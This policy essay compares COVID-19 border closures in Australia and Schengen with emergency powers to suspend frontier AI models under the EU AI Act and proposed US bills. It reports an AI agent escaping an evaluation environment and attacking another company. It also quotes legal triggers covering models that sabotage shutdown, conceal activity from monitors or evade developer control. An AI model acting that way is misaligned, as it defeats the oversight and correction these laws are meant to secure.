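# COVID-19 border closures as a precedent for emergency suspension of AI models across jurisdictions

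## Border closures, AI deployment and what a precedent can show

In March 2020, Australia banned its own citizens and permanent residents from leaving the country because of COVID-19. Prime Minister Scott Morrison announced the ban on 24 March in *Update on coronavirus measures* (2020), along with the closure of cinemas, auction houses and nail salons. The Australian Government's *(Overseas Travel Ban Emergency Requirements) Determination 2020* (2020) gave the ban legal force at noon the next day, two minutes after it was registered. Morrison's announcement told Australians to expect to live with the virus for "at least six months", but the ban lasted more than a year beyond that. The Australian Department of Home Affairs announced in *Fully vaccinated Australians ready for take-off from 1 November 2021* (2021) that fully vaccinated Australians could leave without an exemption from that date,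 while everyone else had to wait longer.

The ban was an emergency suspension, a temporary official order that stops an activity at once, before the usual inquiry is complete. Governments have begun to consider such orders for artificial intelligence, and one has already used its powers to similar effect. In June 2026, a US order against foreign access to two models led their developer, Anthropic, to switch both off worldwide for 18 days. Governments have little other experience of suspending AI, but they have years of experience with closed borders, much of which auditors, courts and official inquiries have examined. The two cases examined most closely here are Australia's travel restrictions and the border checks that European countries restored between themselves.

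### The Schengen Area and free movement

The Schengen Area is a group of 29 European countries that have abolished routine checks at their shared borders. It had 26 members when the pandemic began. *European Commission declares Cyprus ready to join the Schengen Area* (The Brussels Times, 2026) lists the current members as 25 European Union (EU) countries plus Switzerland, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Cyprus may join in July 2027.

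Free movement, the right of EU citizens to travel to any EU country and live there, is separate from passport-free travel within Schengen. It also applies in Ireland, which has stayed outside Schengen. A French citizen landing in Dublin has to show a passport or national identity card but still has the right to enter. Restoring passport checks therefore does not in itself take the right away, as the European Court of Auditors, the EU's audit body, explained in *Free movement in the EU during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022). During the pandemic, governments restricted free movement and used border checks to enforce the restrictions. They banned non-essential travel, or required a negative test or a period of quarantine, and then posted officers at the border to turn back people who did not comply.

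The Schengen Borders Code, an EU law, lets a country in the Schengen area temporarily restore internal border controls if it faces a serious threat to public policy or internal security. The controls must be a last resort and proportionate, meaning that they suit their aim and go no further than it requires. Each country decides for itself whether to restore them, because public health is a national responsibility in the EU. It must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, which monitors whether the controls comply with EU law. According to the European Court of Auditors, 14 EU countries restored controls to enforce COVID-19 travel rules, and the number peaked in April 2020.

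### Federal and state powers in Australia

Australia is a federation of six states and two territories. Its constitution lets the federal parliament make laws about quarantine, while the states have their own public health powers and emergency laws that predate the federation. Official accounts differ on the limits of the federal power. The Parliamentary Education Office, in *Under the Constitution is quarantine an Australian Government power?*, says it is exclusive over movement in and out of the country. Maclean is more cautious in *Commonwealth human biosecurity powers*, a briefing for members of parliament, writing that the High Court has never defined the extent of the power and that some parts of a pandemic response probably lie outside it.

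Practice in 2020 fits the cautious reading better. The federal government decided who could fly in or out, but the states ran the hotels where arriving passengers quarantined for 14 days, and did so under state law. The number of rooms a state was willing to staff could therefore limit international arrivals. Western Australia also closed its own border by emergency directions, and the High Court of Australia had to consider whether these were consistent with the constitution's protection of movement between states. To coordinate, the prime minister and the eight state and territory leaders met as a new body, National Cabinet. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *COVID-19 Response Inquiry Summary Report* credits National Cabinet with a significant part in the national response, and acknowledges that much of the needed workforce and expertise belonged to the states.

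### Who could still enter Australia

Australia's general entry ban, in force from 9 pm on 20 March 2020, exempted citizens, permanent residents and their immediate family, although many people remember the country as having shut out its own citizens. Morrison's *Border Restrictions* (2020) announced these exemptions along with the ban. The border never closed completely. ANAO, Australia's national audit office, counted 458,310 international arrivals between April 2020 and the end of June 2021.

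Citizens ran into other measures. One was the ban on leaving, known as the outward travel restrictions. Another was the system of arrival caps, which from July 2020 limited how many passengers each airline could bring to the main airports. The caps took no account of nationality: a citizen had every right to enter and could still fail to get a seat. The third was the India travel pause of May 2021, a short ban on arrivals by air of anyone who had been in India in the previous 14 days. Of all these measures, only the India travel pause directly barred citizens from coming home. (Hotel quarantine applied to citizens as well, but as a condition of arrival.)

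The common belief is understandable. Citizens really were stranded abroad, and many people told the government-commissioned inquiry that they felt the state had failed in its duty of care to them. But the error matters for anyone who treats Australia as a model, because a ban that exempts citizens, a quota on seats and a ban on one travel route are different measures, and each has to be justified separately.

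### The International Health Regulations

Countries had common rules for such a situation. The International Health Regulations, adopted through the World Health Organization (WHO), are binding rules on cross-border health risks, and 196 states are party to them, according to WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025). The 2024 amendments took effect in September 2025, so the closures of 2020 fell under the older text.

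The International Health Regulations generally discouraged border closures. As the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) summarises them, Articles 25 and 28 forbid states to keep out ships and aircraft on public health grounds. Article 43 allows exceptions. During an international health emergency, a state may go beyond WHO's recommendations if it has scientific grounds, no reasonable alternative would restrict traffic less, and it reviews the measure within three months. A state that refuses entry to travellers, or delays them by more than 24 hours, must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours.

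WHO may then ask the state to reconsider but cannot overrule it. This weakness was clear from the start of the emergency. The *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) Emergency Committee* advised against any restriction on travel or trade on 30 January 2020, the day WHO declared the international emergency. Two days later, Australia agreed to bar foreign nationals arriving from China.

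### How a frontier AI model reaches its users

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets through training, and the software that computes with them. Deployment means making the model available to users, and what a suspension can achieve depends on how the developer does this.

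Many frontier models run only in the data centres of their developer or a cloud company. Users send requests over the internet and receive replies without having a copy of the model, and people in Nairobi and Oslo may share the same machines in a third country. The operator suspends such a model by no longer answering requests. This takes effect immediately and is easy to undo because the parameters remain on the servers. When the US government lifted its June 2026 controls, Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day, in an announcement that Willison (2026) reproduced.

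Other companies build such models into their own products, which send requests to the developer's servers and pass the replies on, sometimes to customers who don't know which model they are using. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) appears on the company's website above notices of two such partnerships. Tata Consultancy Services plans to give Anthropic's Claude models to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and to build products on them for banks, hospitals and public bodies. DXC Technology plans to integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. If the developer has to withdraw a model, every product built on it loses it the same day. Some firms can switch to another model within hours. Others will have tested and approved only the one, so the suspension causes them an outage even though the order didn't name them.

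The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters for anyone to download. Anyone with the necessary hardware can then run a copy offline, without asking the developer. Small models need only modest hardware. Willison wrote in November 2026 about running Qwen 3.8 27B, from a Chinese family of open-weight models, on a laptop. The largest models need a rack of specialised chips, which many companies and universities can rent. A government can order the developer to take the files down and companies under its authority to stop offering the model as a service, but copies already downloaded will keep working in that country and everywhere else. A suspension could therefore stop an open-weight model if it came before release, but a month later it would mostly slow the model's spread.

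For models on central servers, the difficulty is instead that an order can reach much further than its text. The directive of June 2026 did not require a general shutdown, as the digital policy site CADE pointed out in *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026). It barred foreign nationals from using the two models, whether they were inside or outside the United States, and this included Anthropic's own foreign staff. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) attributed the worldwide shutdown, which cut off Americans too, to the difficulty of restricting use by nationality alone. A service can usually guess which country a request comes from, but it has no comparable way of knowing the user's nationality.

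A government's power to suspend an AI model depends on where the developer and its machines are. A country that hosts neither can tell a foreign company to stop serving its residents, and the company can block that country and keep operating elsewhere. A country that is home to the developer can, in practice, switch the model off worldwide. Border closures had no equivalent. When Australia stopped its citizens from flying out, foreign airports lost some passengers, but Australia had no power to close those airports.

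### Two senses of "precedent"

In law, a precedent is an earlier decision that later courts must follow, or at least consider, when the same legal question comes up. The border closures produced some of these. Maclean describes two challenges in Australia's Federal Court, both of which the government won: *Newman v Minister for Health and Aged Care*, over the India travel pause, and *LibertyWorks Inc v Commonwealth of Australia*, over the outward travel restrictions. An Australian health minister who closes the border again can rely on those rulings. They give no government any power over an AI model, and a US court reviewing an export control would not have to follow them.

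The border closures are a precedent for AI only in the everyday sense, as evidence of how institutions behave, which is useful even where no legal rule carries over. Ministers under pressure had to find a legal power, decide whom to exempt, deal with neighbours who had made other choices, and eventually lift the restrictions. Some of what they did contradicted what the same institutions had expected of themselves. In 2019 an expert review for Australia's health department concluded that nobody should attempt to control a pandemic with international travel restrictions and mass quarantine, so the country had no plan for either. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's inquiry summary, planners had ruled out border closures and some other measures as unlikely ever to be tolerated or used. The government was using them within weeks of the outbreak. A published plan is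 evidently a poor guide to what a government will do in an emergency, and that may well be true for AI too.

This kind of evidence has limits that a binding ruling does not. Australia is an island with few points of entry, the Schengen countries had decades of shared rules, and both were dealing with a virus. A pattern found in both cases deserves some weight if its cause would also be present in an AI suspension. Such causes might include a minister's fear of blame for reopening too early or an exemption office with too few staff. A pattern caused by the virus or by geography is weak evidence about AI.

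### Two claims to test

The contrast between how Australia's exit ban began and how it ended suggests that, in general, emergency suspensions start quickly and end slowly. Both claims need some care, even though they sound obvious.

The speed of a suspension depends on when you start counting. Australia's exit ban took legal force about a day after it was announced, but nine weeks after the country listed COVID-19 as a disease under its Biosecurity Act on 21 January 2020. Both intervals matter to an official who has to stop a dangerous AI model, and a well-drafted power shortens only the one between the decision and its legal force.

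Some emergency restrictions end quickly. The India travel pause ended after 12 days and the controls on Anthropic's models after 18. A long restriction may also be justified. The virus was still circulating in 2021, and for much of that year most Australians were not yet vaccinated. Slow endings matter more when a restriction outlasts its reasons, or continues because nobody has to show that those reasons still hold. The usual protection is an expiry date, on which a measure ends unless someone renews it. The emergency declaration underlying Australia's exit ban had one from the start. It was due to lapse on 18 June 2020 unless the Governor-General extended it (Australian Government 2020), and repeated extensions kept it in force until 17 April 2022.

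## Emergency powers to suspend AI models in current laws and bills

European Union officials already have the legal power to take a frontier AI model off the market. The United States has no statute written for that purpose. Members of Congress proposed several in the second half of 2026, after the June export-control order against Anthropic's models and a July incident in which OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company. The EU law and the two House bills described below differ most in how a suspension ends. Only the FRONTIER Act, one of the House bills, gives an emergency order an expiry date.

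### The EU AI Act: national action against dangerous systems

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes an AI system, meaning a product such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants, from the model inside it. National regulators called market surveillance authorities supervise most systems. Articles 79 and 81 set out what happens when one of them suspects that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights:

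1. The regulator evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. It has no deadline for this.
2. If the system does not comply, the regulator orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it, within 15 working days at most.
3. If the company fails to do so, the regulator provisionally bans or restricts the system in its own country and notifies the Commission and the other member states.
4. The Commission and the other states have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice that the Act prohibits outright, such as social scoring. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and the other states must impose restrictions too.
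5. If somebody objects, the Union safeguard procedure begins. The Commission consults both sides and decides within six months of the notification, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. Either every member state then restricts the system, or the first one lifts its ban.

The first country's ban stays in force while the other countries decide. But a contested case could take more than six months to produce an EU-wide ban, not counting the evaluation. Regulators must also normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before they act, although EU product-safety law lets them act first and hear the company afterwards in urgent cases.

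The powers above apply when a system breaks a rule. Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. Under it, the regulator can require the company to remove the danger by a date the regulator sets, and the Commission then reviews that demand, with no deadline for the review. "High-risk" is a legal category for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and Article 80 lets regulators reclassify a system that its provider has wrongly left out. A general-purpose chatbot would usually fall outside the category.

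The 2026 amendments to the Act, which came from the Digital Omnibus package that the Commission proposed in November 2025, mainly postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Until those obligations apply, companies have fewer rules to breach, so an early case under Article 79 is most likely to concern a prohibited practice.

### The EU AI Act: the Commission and general-purpose models

The Commission has a more direct power over the models themselves. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model, with access to the source code if necessary, either to investigate a systemic risk or because the developer's documents are not enough to establish whether it complies. A systemic risk is roughly a risk of large-scale harm in the EU from one of the most capable models. Article 93 allows the Commission to request that the developer comply with its obligations, reduce the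 risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, and they are loosely worded. The Commission may demand risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but a withdrawal measure need only be necessary and appropriate. The article sets no deadline for the Commission, no expiry date for the measure and no criterion for lifting it.

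A developer would have two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, and the model would stay off the market in the meantime unless the court ordered otherwise. EU law requires every Commission measure to be proportionate, so a withdrawal could not lawfully continue indefinitely after the risk had gone, but the developer would have to raise the issue. The procedure seems designed for negotiation, since the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" first and the Commission can accept binding commitments instead of a ban.

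### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American text is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", defined as a present or impending risk, both foreseeable and material, of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must be one in which the model helps someone build a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberweapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

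The secretary could stop a model's training and its use inside the company, as well as its deployment. An order could also cover only certain users, purposes or means of access, or apply only while a particular safeguard is missing. Unless the secretary decides otherwise, an order would extend to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs. This would prevent a company from avoiding the order by retraining the model slightly and releasing it under a new name.

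Orders would come in two stages, provisional and final. The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, and it would bind the company on receipt. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this if the danger were too imminent. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, where the secretary would have to prove that adequate evidence supports the order. The secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If both sides used all their time, the secretary would have five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expired.

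A final order would require a written finding and lapse after 90 days. The secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at the time. Every order, provisional or final, would have to state the criteria for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once those criteria were met or the imminent risk had passed. The company could apply to have the order lifted at any time and would get an answer within 14 days.

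Except for certain constitutional claims, courts could not review a provisional order until a final order followed, and then only the federal district court in Washington, D.C. could hear the case. Defying an order would carry penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill defines deployment as making a model available in "interstate or foreign commerce", so an order could cut off customers abroad as well as in the United States. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. It would probably not bind someone in another country who was unconnected to the developer and had already downloaded an open-weight model.

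Another clause would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan presents this as a general rule for the federal government. But an order that officials justified on other grounds, such as keeping a sensitive technology from foreigners, might fall outside the clause and so avoid the 45-day limit.

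The FRONTIER Act is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's legislative tracking page. AI bills have generally moved slowly in the House. Committees approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The terms above come from the July text. In November, *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI post on a risk-management blog, described an updated version with broader incident reporting and penalties for near misses.

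### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, as saying that no current law guarantees that companies can do this. The requirement would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model offered through a hosted service, if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. A developer that only published an open-weight model for download would seem to fall outside that definition, although the Department of Homeland Security could revise it.

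The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended model behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage. They also include cases in which a model, even without causing harm, sabotages a lawful shutdown instruction, conceals its activity from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. The secretary could therefore act on a warning sign well short of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, but only after an incident had occurred, whereas the Secretary of Commerce could act on a forecast.

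The bill excludes incidents during structured testing, so it is unclear whether it would have covered the incident that preceded it. According to Roll Call, an agent running on OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July during an internal OpenAI evaluation. The bill describes red-teaming, a form of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exception stopped applying when the agent escaped that environment. A developer could respond that the whole episode was a test, and that an unreleased model is not one the company offers to customers.

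The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's parameters, tell users how the order affects them and confirm that it had complied. Ignoring the order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations, such as having no working shutdown mechanism, up to $2 million a day. The company could petition the secretary within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. The petition would fail automatically if the secretary did not reply within five days. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

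The bill has no provision for when an order ends. A company that repaired its model in the third month would have missed both deadlines and would have no formal way to ask for the order to be lifted. The secretary could presumably revoke the order but would have no duty to review it. The *AI Kill Switch Act* was introduced on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917, according to its official congressional record. Neither it nor the FRONTIER Act had become law by early December.

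### Anthropic's draft and the need for a judge

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, which Politico published in October. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The judge could agree only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control imminently threatened to cause more than $1 billion in damage or to kill or severely injure more than 50 people. Outside evaluators who found such a threat would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

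Critics objected that these thresholds are high and that Anthropic, which the bill would regulate, had written it. The first objection also applies to the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same figures. The larger difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce act alone, with court review coming later. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that safety advocates called Anthropic's bill the weaker of the two, partly because its evaluators would need no licence. They also disliked its override of some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of the override was imprecise and promised to rewrite it, while a spokesperson called the policies "sensible".

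Getting a judge's approval can be quick if a judge is on call, as with urgent search warrants. Providing enough evidence is harder. An official with an alarming test result and two days to act may be unable to show a court that mass casualties are imminent, even if suspending the model would be prudent.

### Proposals still without a bill text

The Senate's Republican majority leader, John Thune, has been negotiating another bill with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reported that the government could block the release of models it judged unsafe and that companies could challenge the decision in federal court. By 14 September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how strong the power should be. On 16 September, a coalition of advocacy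 groups wrote to the Senate, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asking for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further, but not for an emergency suspension power.

In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. In her office's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs described the act's "targeted emergency authority" as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The announcement also promises due process. The sponsors are still collecting comments on the text.

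California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations the day before. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to build a kill switch, as Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, whereas the new recommendations would let the state order the use of one. The decision now passes to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who has promised to move quickly on legislation from January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

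If California did legislate for shutdown orders, the FRONTIER Act might not override that law, because the bill's override covers state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. A company could then face federal and Californian orders over the same model, with different conditions for lifting each. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong commentary, the sponsors had narrowed the override from the blanket version in an earlier draft. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws already enacted in California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

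### The powers compared

A dash in the table marks a point on which the sponsors' announcements and the press reports give no detail.

| Power and status | Trigger | Who orders | What they can order | How fast | Reach abroad | Penalties | Court review | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 79–82 (law) | Dangerous system that breaks the Act, or a compliant high-risk one | National regulator | Correction, withdrawal, recall, national ban | Up to 15 working days to comply; months to spread across the EU | EU market | Set nationally, within EU limits | National courts | No fixed expiry date; Commission can overrule a contested ban |
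| EU AI Act, Article 93 (law) | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal, recall | No deadline | EU market | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU courts | No expiry date or exit criterion |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Secretary of Commerce | Full or partial halt to training, deployment or internal use | On receipt | Covers foreign customers | $10 million per violation per day; prison | After the final order | Lapses after 45 or 90 days; exit criteria in every order |
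| AI Kill Switch Act (House bill) | Incident that has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Any proportionate step, up to shutdown | No fixed deadline | No territorial limit stated | $20 million a day | Appeals court, within 60 days | No expiry date or exit criterion |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk, same figures as FRONTIER | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Suspension | After a court order | — | — | Before the suspension | — |
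| Senate draft | Model judged unsafe | Federal government | Block on release | — | — | — | Federal court | — |
| SAFE AI Act (outline) | "Serious and immediate danger" | Federal government | Stopping the model | — | — | Civil penalties | — | — |
| California (recommendations) | Emergency | State government | Shutdown; cap on self-improvement | Immediately | — | — | — | — |

The gaps in the bottom rows may close as drafting continues. Those in the finished texts matter more because they determine what happens if officials do nothing. The model would come back under the FRONTIER Act but stay off under the AI Kill Switch Act, where the secretary could defeat the company's petition by not answering it. In the EU, a national regulator must tell the Commission how long its ban will last, but the law sets no maximum, and the ban spreads if the other countries don't respond.

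An expiry date does not guarantee a short suspension, as Australia's repeated extensions of its emergency declaration showed. The FRONTIER Act sets stricter conditions for an extension, requiring a fresh written finding and notice to Congress within three days. But the same secretary would make each finding, the number of renewals has no limit, and a court could overturn a finding only on narrow grounds, for instance if it were arbitrary or unlawful. After four or five renewals, the finding could become a formality. The exit criteria are the better protection, provided that the secretary writes them precisely. A hearing officer can check a criterion such as "the developer has fixed the flaw that let users bypass the safeguard", but not one such as "the model is safe".

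Bureau of AI objects that neither "emergency" in California's plan nor "serious and immediate danger" in the SAFE AI Act specifies what evidence would be enough. With triggers this vague, it will also be hard to show that an emergency has ended.

### The constitutional objection in the United States

Unlike an EU order, a US order suspending an AI model would face the claim that software is speech under the First Amendment. Rinehart's *Would It Even Be Constitutional to Pause AI?* (2024) sets out this argument in relation to proposals to halt the training of large models. Two cases from the 1990s disputes over encryption support it. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal appeals court treated source code as protected speech and struck down export controls on encryption software, and in *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. Rinehart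 also found no clear authority for a pause among the president's existing emergency powers and concluded that Congress would probably have to grant it.

The 2026 bills would answer that last point if any of them passed. The free-speech precedents are weaker than they look. The court in *Bernstein* withdrew its opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one. The *Junger* court said that judges should consider what code does as well as what it expresses, and it applied a test that the government can pass if it has a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing ideas. Preventing a model from carrying out cyberattacks looks like such an interest. The Supreme Court has not ruled on these questions.

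The strength of the objection probably depends on the kind of model. A ban on publishing an open-weight model resembles the encryption cases, because the government would be stopping someone from publishing a file. An order to stop a company from running a model on its own servers looks more like regulating a dangerous service, although users could argue that they have a right to receive the model's output.

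The FRONTIER Act's more serious weakness may be that it would delay most judicial review for up to 45 days. American courts have long required prompt review by a judge when officials stop speech before it happens. The Act makes an exception for claims that the law itself, or the secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional, but it is doubtful that a company could use this exception to argue only that a particular order violated its freedom of speech. Anthropic's draft avoids the problem by requiring officials to go to a judge first.

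### Proposals for an international halt

None of these texts requires officials to consult governments outside the EU or the United States before cutting off their residents' access to a model, or to inform those governments afterwards. The FRONTIER Act requires notice only to Congress. EU regulators must notify one another and the Commission, much as Schengen countries do when they restore border controls. States that closed their borders to travellers at least had to give WHO their reasons.

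Proposals to fill this gap go well beyond notification. Advocates of a compute "pause button" want governments to be able to halt the most dangerous AI work by controlling the hardware it needs. A few manufacturers make advanced AI chips, and most of the chips are in large data centres, so they are easier to find than software. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), by Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a coordinated halt would require governments to know where the chips are, check what they are used for, control the production of new ones and keep the parameters of dangerous models from spreading. Most of these measures would have to be in place before an emergency, because governments could not compile a reliable register of the world's AI chips in a week.

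Chatham House, the London policy institute, has argued for the more modest step of agreeing crisis protocols between governments in advance. These would require neither new hardware nor consent to a halt. Two governments could settle now which officials will call each other, what evidence they will share, and how much warning a hospital abroad will get before its software stops working. Such an agreement could not force a country to suspend a model, but it could give other countries time to switch to a substitute and a named official to ask when the model will return.

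## Imposing a ban within days: Australia in March 2020

Between 1 February and 25 March 2020, Australia imposed seven restrictions on international travel. The first barred foreign nationals arriving from China, and the last barred Australian citizens and permanent residents from leaving the country. Six of the seven took effect within two days of the expert advice that accompanied them. The government had an emergency law it had never used and no plan for closing the border. The most detailed account is the Australian National Audit Office's *Management of International Travel Restrictions during COVID-19* (2021), for which auditors reviewed briefings, emails and the transcript of a messaging app.

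### From the China ban to the exit ban

On 31 January, the day before the first ban, Australia's chief medical officer advised the government that the evidence did not support stopping flights from China. Later that day, the United States barred foreign nationals who had been in China in the previous 14 days. On 1 February, the Australian Health Protection Principal Committee (AHPPC), in which the chief medical officer meets the chief health officers of the states and territories, recommended refusing entry to people who had left or passed through mainland China. The government agreed immediately. It banned foreign nationals for an initial 14 days and told returning citizens, permanent residents and their families to isolate for 14 days.

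After that, ministers went further than the committee, and each ban made the next easier to justify. On 29 February, AHPPC rated Iran a greater risk than any country except China but recommended no ban, because it did not want people to expect bans on one country after another to keep working. The government banned arrivals from Iran anyway. On 4 March, the committee said that border measures could no longer keep the virus out and opposed extending them to the many countries where it was spreading. The government added South Korea the next day. When AHPPC considered Italy on 10 March, it still saw little use in further restrictions but noted that a ban would be consistent with the one on South Korea.

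Restricting cruise ships took longer. On 9 March, AHPPC supported some restrictions if companies had time to change their routes. It warned that a ship with more than 1,000 passengers would overwhelm any state that had to quarantine them without help. On 15 March, the government decided to close Australian ports to international cruise ships. The ban exempted ships that had left a foreign port before that day and were sailing directly to Australia. *COVID-19 Legislative response* (Maclean and Elphick, 2020), a parliamentary library briefing, reports that at least four ships qualified, including the Ruby Princess. The chief medical officer later linked that ship to more than 600 cases.

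By mid-March, Australia was barring foreign nationals from four countries while the virus spread in dozens. On 18 March, the Australian Health Protection Principal Committee (AHPPC) stated that there was no longer a strong basis for singling out those four. It said that either lifting all the bans or extending them to every country would be consistent. Lifting them was an option because every arriving traveller now had to self-isolate and fewer foreigners were coming. This left ministers with a political choice, and they considered the advice on 19 March. New Zealand announced that it was closing its border to foreign nationals, and later the same day Australia announced its general entry ban, to begin the next evening. The government said it acted because about 80% of Australia's cases were people infected overseas.

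With the exit ban, the decision came before the written recommendations instead of after them. The government decided on the ban on 24 March, and Morrison announced it that evening. The chief medical officer and the head of the Department of Home Affairs, which runs the border, sent their written recommendations the next day, when it would have been awkward to recommend anything else. The ban took effect at noon that day, 15 hours after the announcement.

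Hotel quarantine followed in the same week. On 26 March, the chief medical officer suggested in an email that there must be many empty airport hotels. Two days later, hotel quarantine was compulsory for arriving travellers.

The table gives the sequence as ANAO recorded it.

| Measure | Expert advice | Decision | In force | Advice to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry ban, China | 1 February: in favour | 1 February | 1 February | Same day |
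| Entry ban, Iran | 29 February: high risk, but no ban recommended | 29 February | 1 March | 1 day |
| Entry ban, South Korea | 4 March: against wider bans | 5 March | 5 March | 1 day |
| Entry ban, Italy | 10 March: of limited use, but consistent | 11 March | 11 March | 1 day |
| Cruise ship ban | 9 March: some restrictions, with notice | 15 March | 16 March | 7 days |
| Entry ban, all countries | 18 March: lift all bans or extend them to all | 19 March | 20 March, 9 pm | 2 days |
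| Exit ban | 25 March: in favour | 24 March | 25 March, noon | Hours, but after the decision |
| Hotel quarantine | 26 March: in favour | 27 March | 28 March, 11.59 pm | 2 days |

### Why there was no plan

Australia had once planned for closed borders. Its 2005 influenza plan noted that an island could delay a pandemic better than most countries, as Australia had in 1918, and committed the government to border measures to achieve such a delay. A 2009 plan for airports discussed temporary bans on both entry and departure, which the prime minister would decide whether to impose.

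The swine flu pandemic of 2009 changed official thinking. Australia screened passengers but did not restrict travel, and a 2011 review criticised even the screening because it continued after the virus was already spreading locally and took up a lot of health workers' time, and because nobody knew when to stop it. In October 2012, the health department commissioned reviews of the research literature. The one on border measures found that in most simulations they delayed the peak of an epidemic by a few weeks at most, and the department based its 2019 advice against them on this finding.

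The literature review made an exception for severe, moderately transmissible diseases that people can pass on without symptoms, for which travel restrictions "could be considered". COVID-19, as it appeared in early 2020, fit that description fairly well, but the exception had not led to any preparations. The influenza plan of August 2019 did not mention travel restrictions or mass quarantine, and officials withdrew the old airport plan the same year. The last exercise to test border measures was in 2006.

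Home Affairs came closer to finding the problem. In February 2018, it ran a "stress test" with other departments, based on an influenza pandemic that began in China and worsened over nine months. The health department argued strongly against closing the border. Home Affairs concluded that existing arrangements could cope with ordinary crises but not with a near-existential one. Officials drafted a briefing for the minister at the department head's request, but neither the head nor the minister received it. A note on the draft suggests that a deputy secretary was uneasy because the briefing drew attention to serious concerns that nobody was addressing, or could address. The minister received the findings in April 2020, weeks after the border closed.

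The government did not plan for further travel bans even after imposing the first. On 1 February 2020, the head of Home Affairs wrote to the prime minister that the government's civil contingency planning was "outdated and not fit for purpose". His department and the health department then drew up an emergency plan, but it dealt only with conditions inside Australia. The health department's COVID-19 plan, published on 18 February, did not mention travel restrictions, although one had been in force for more than two weeks.

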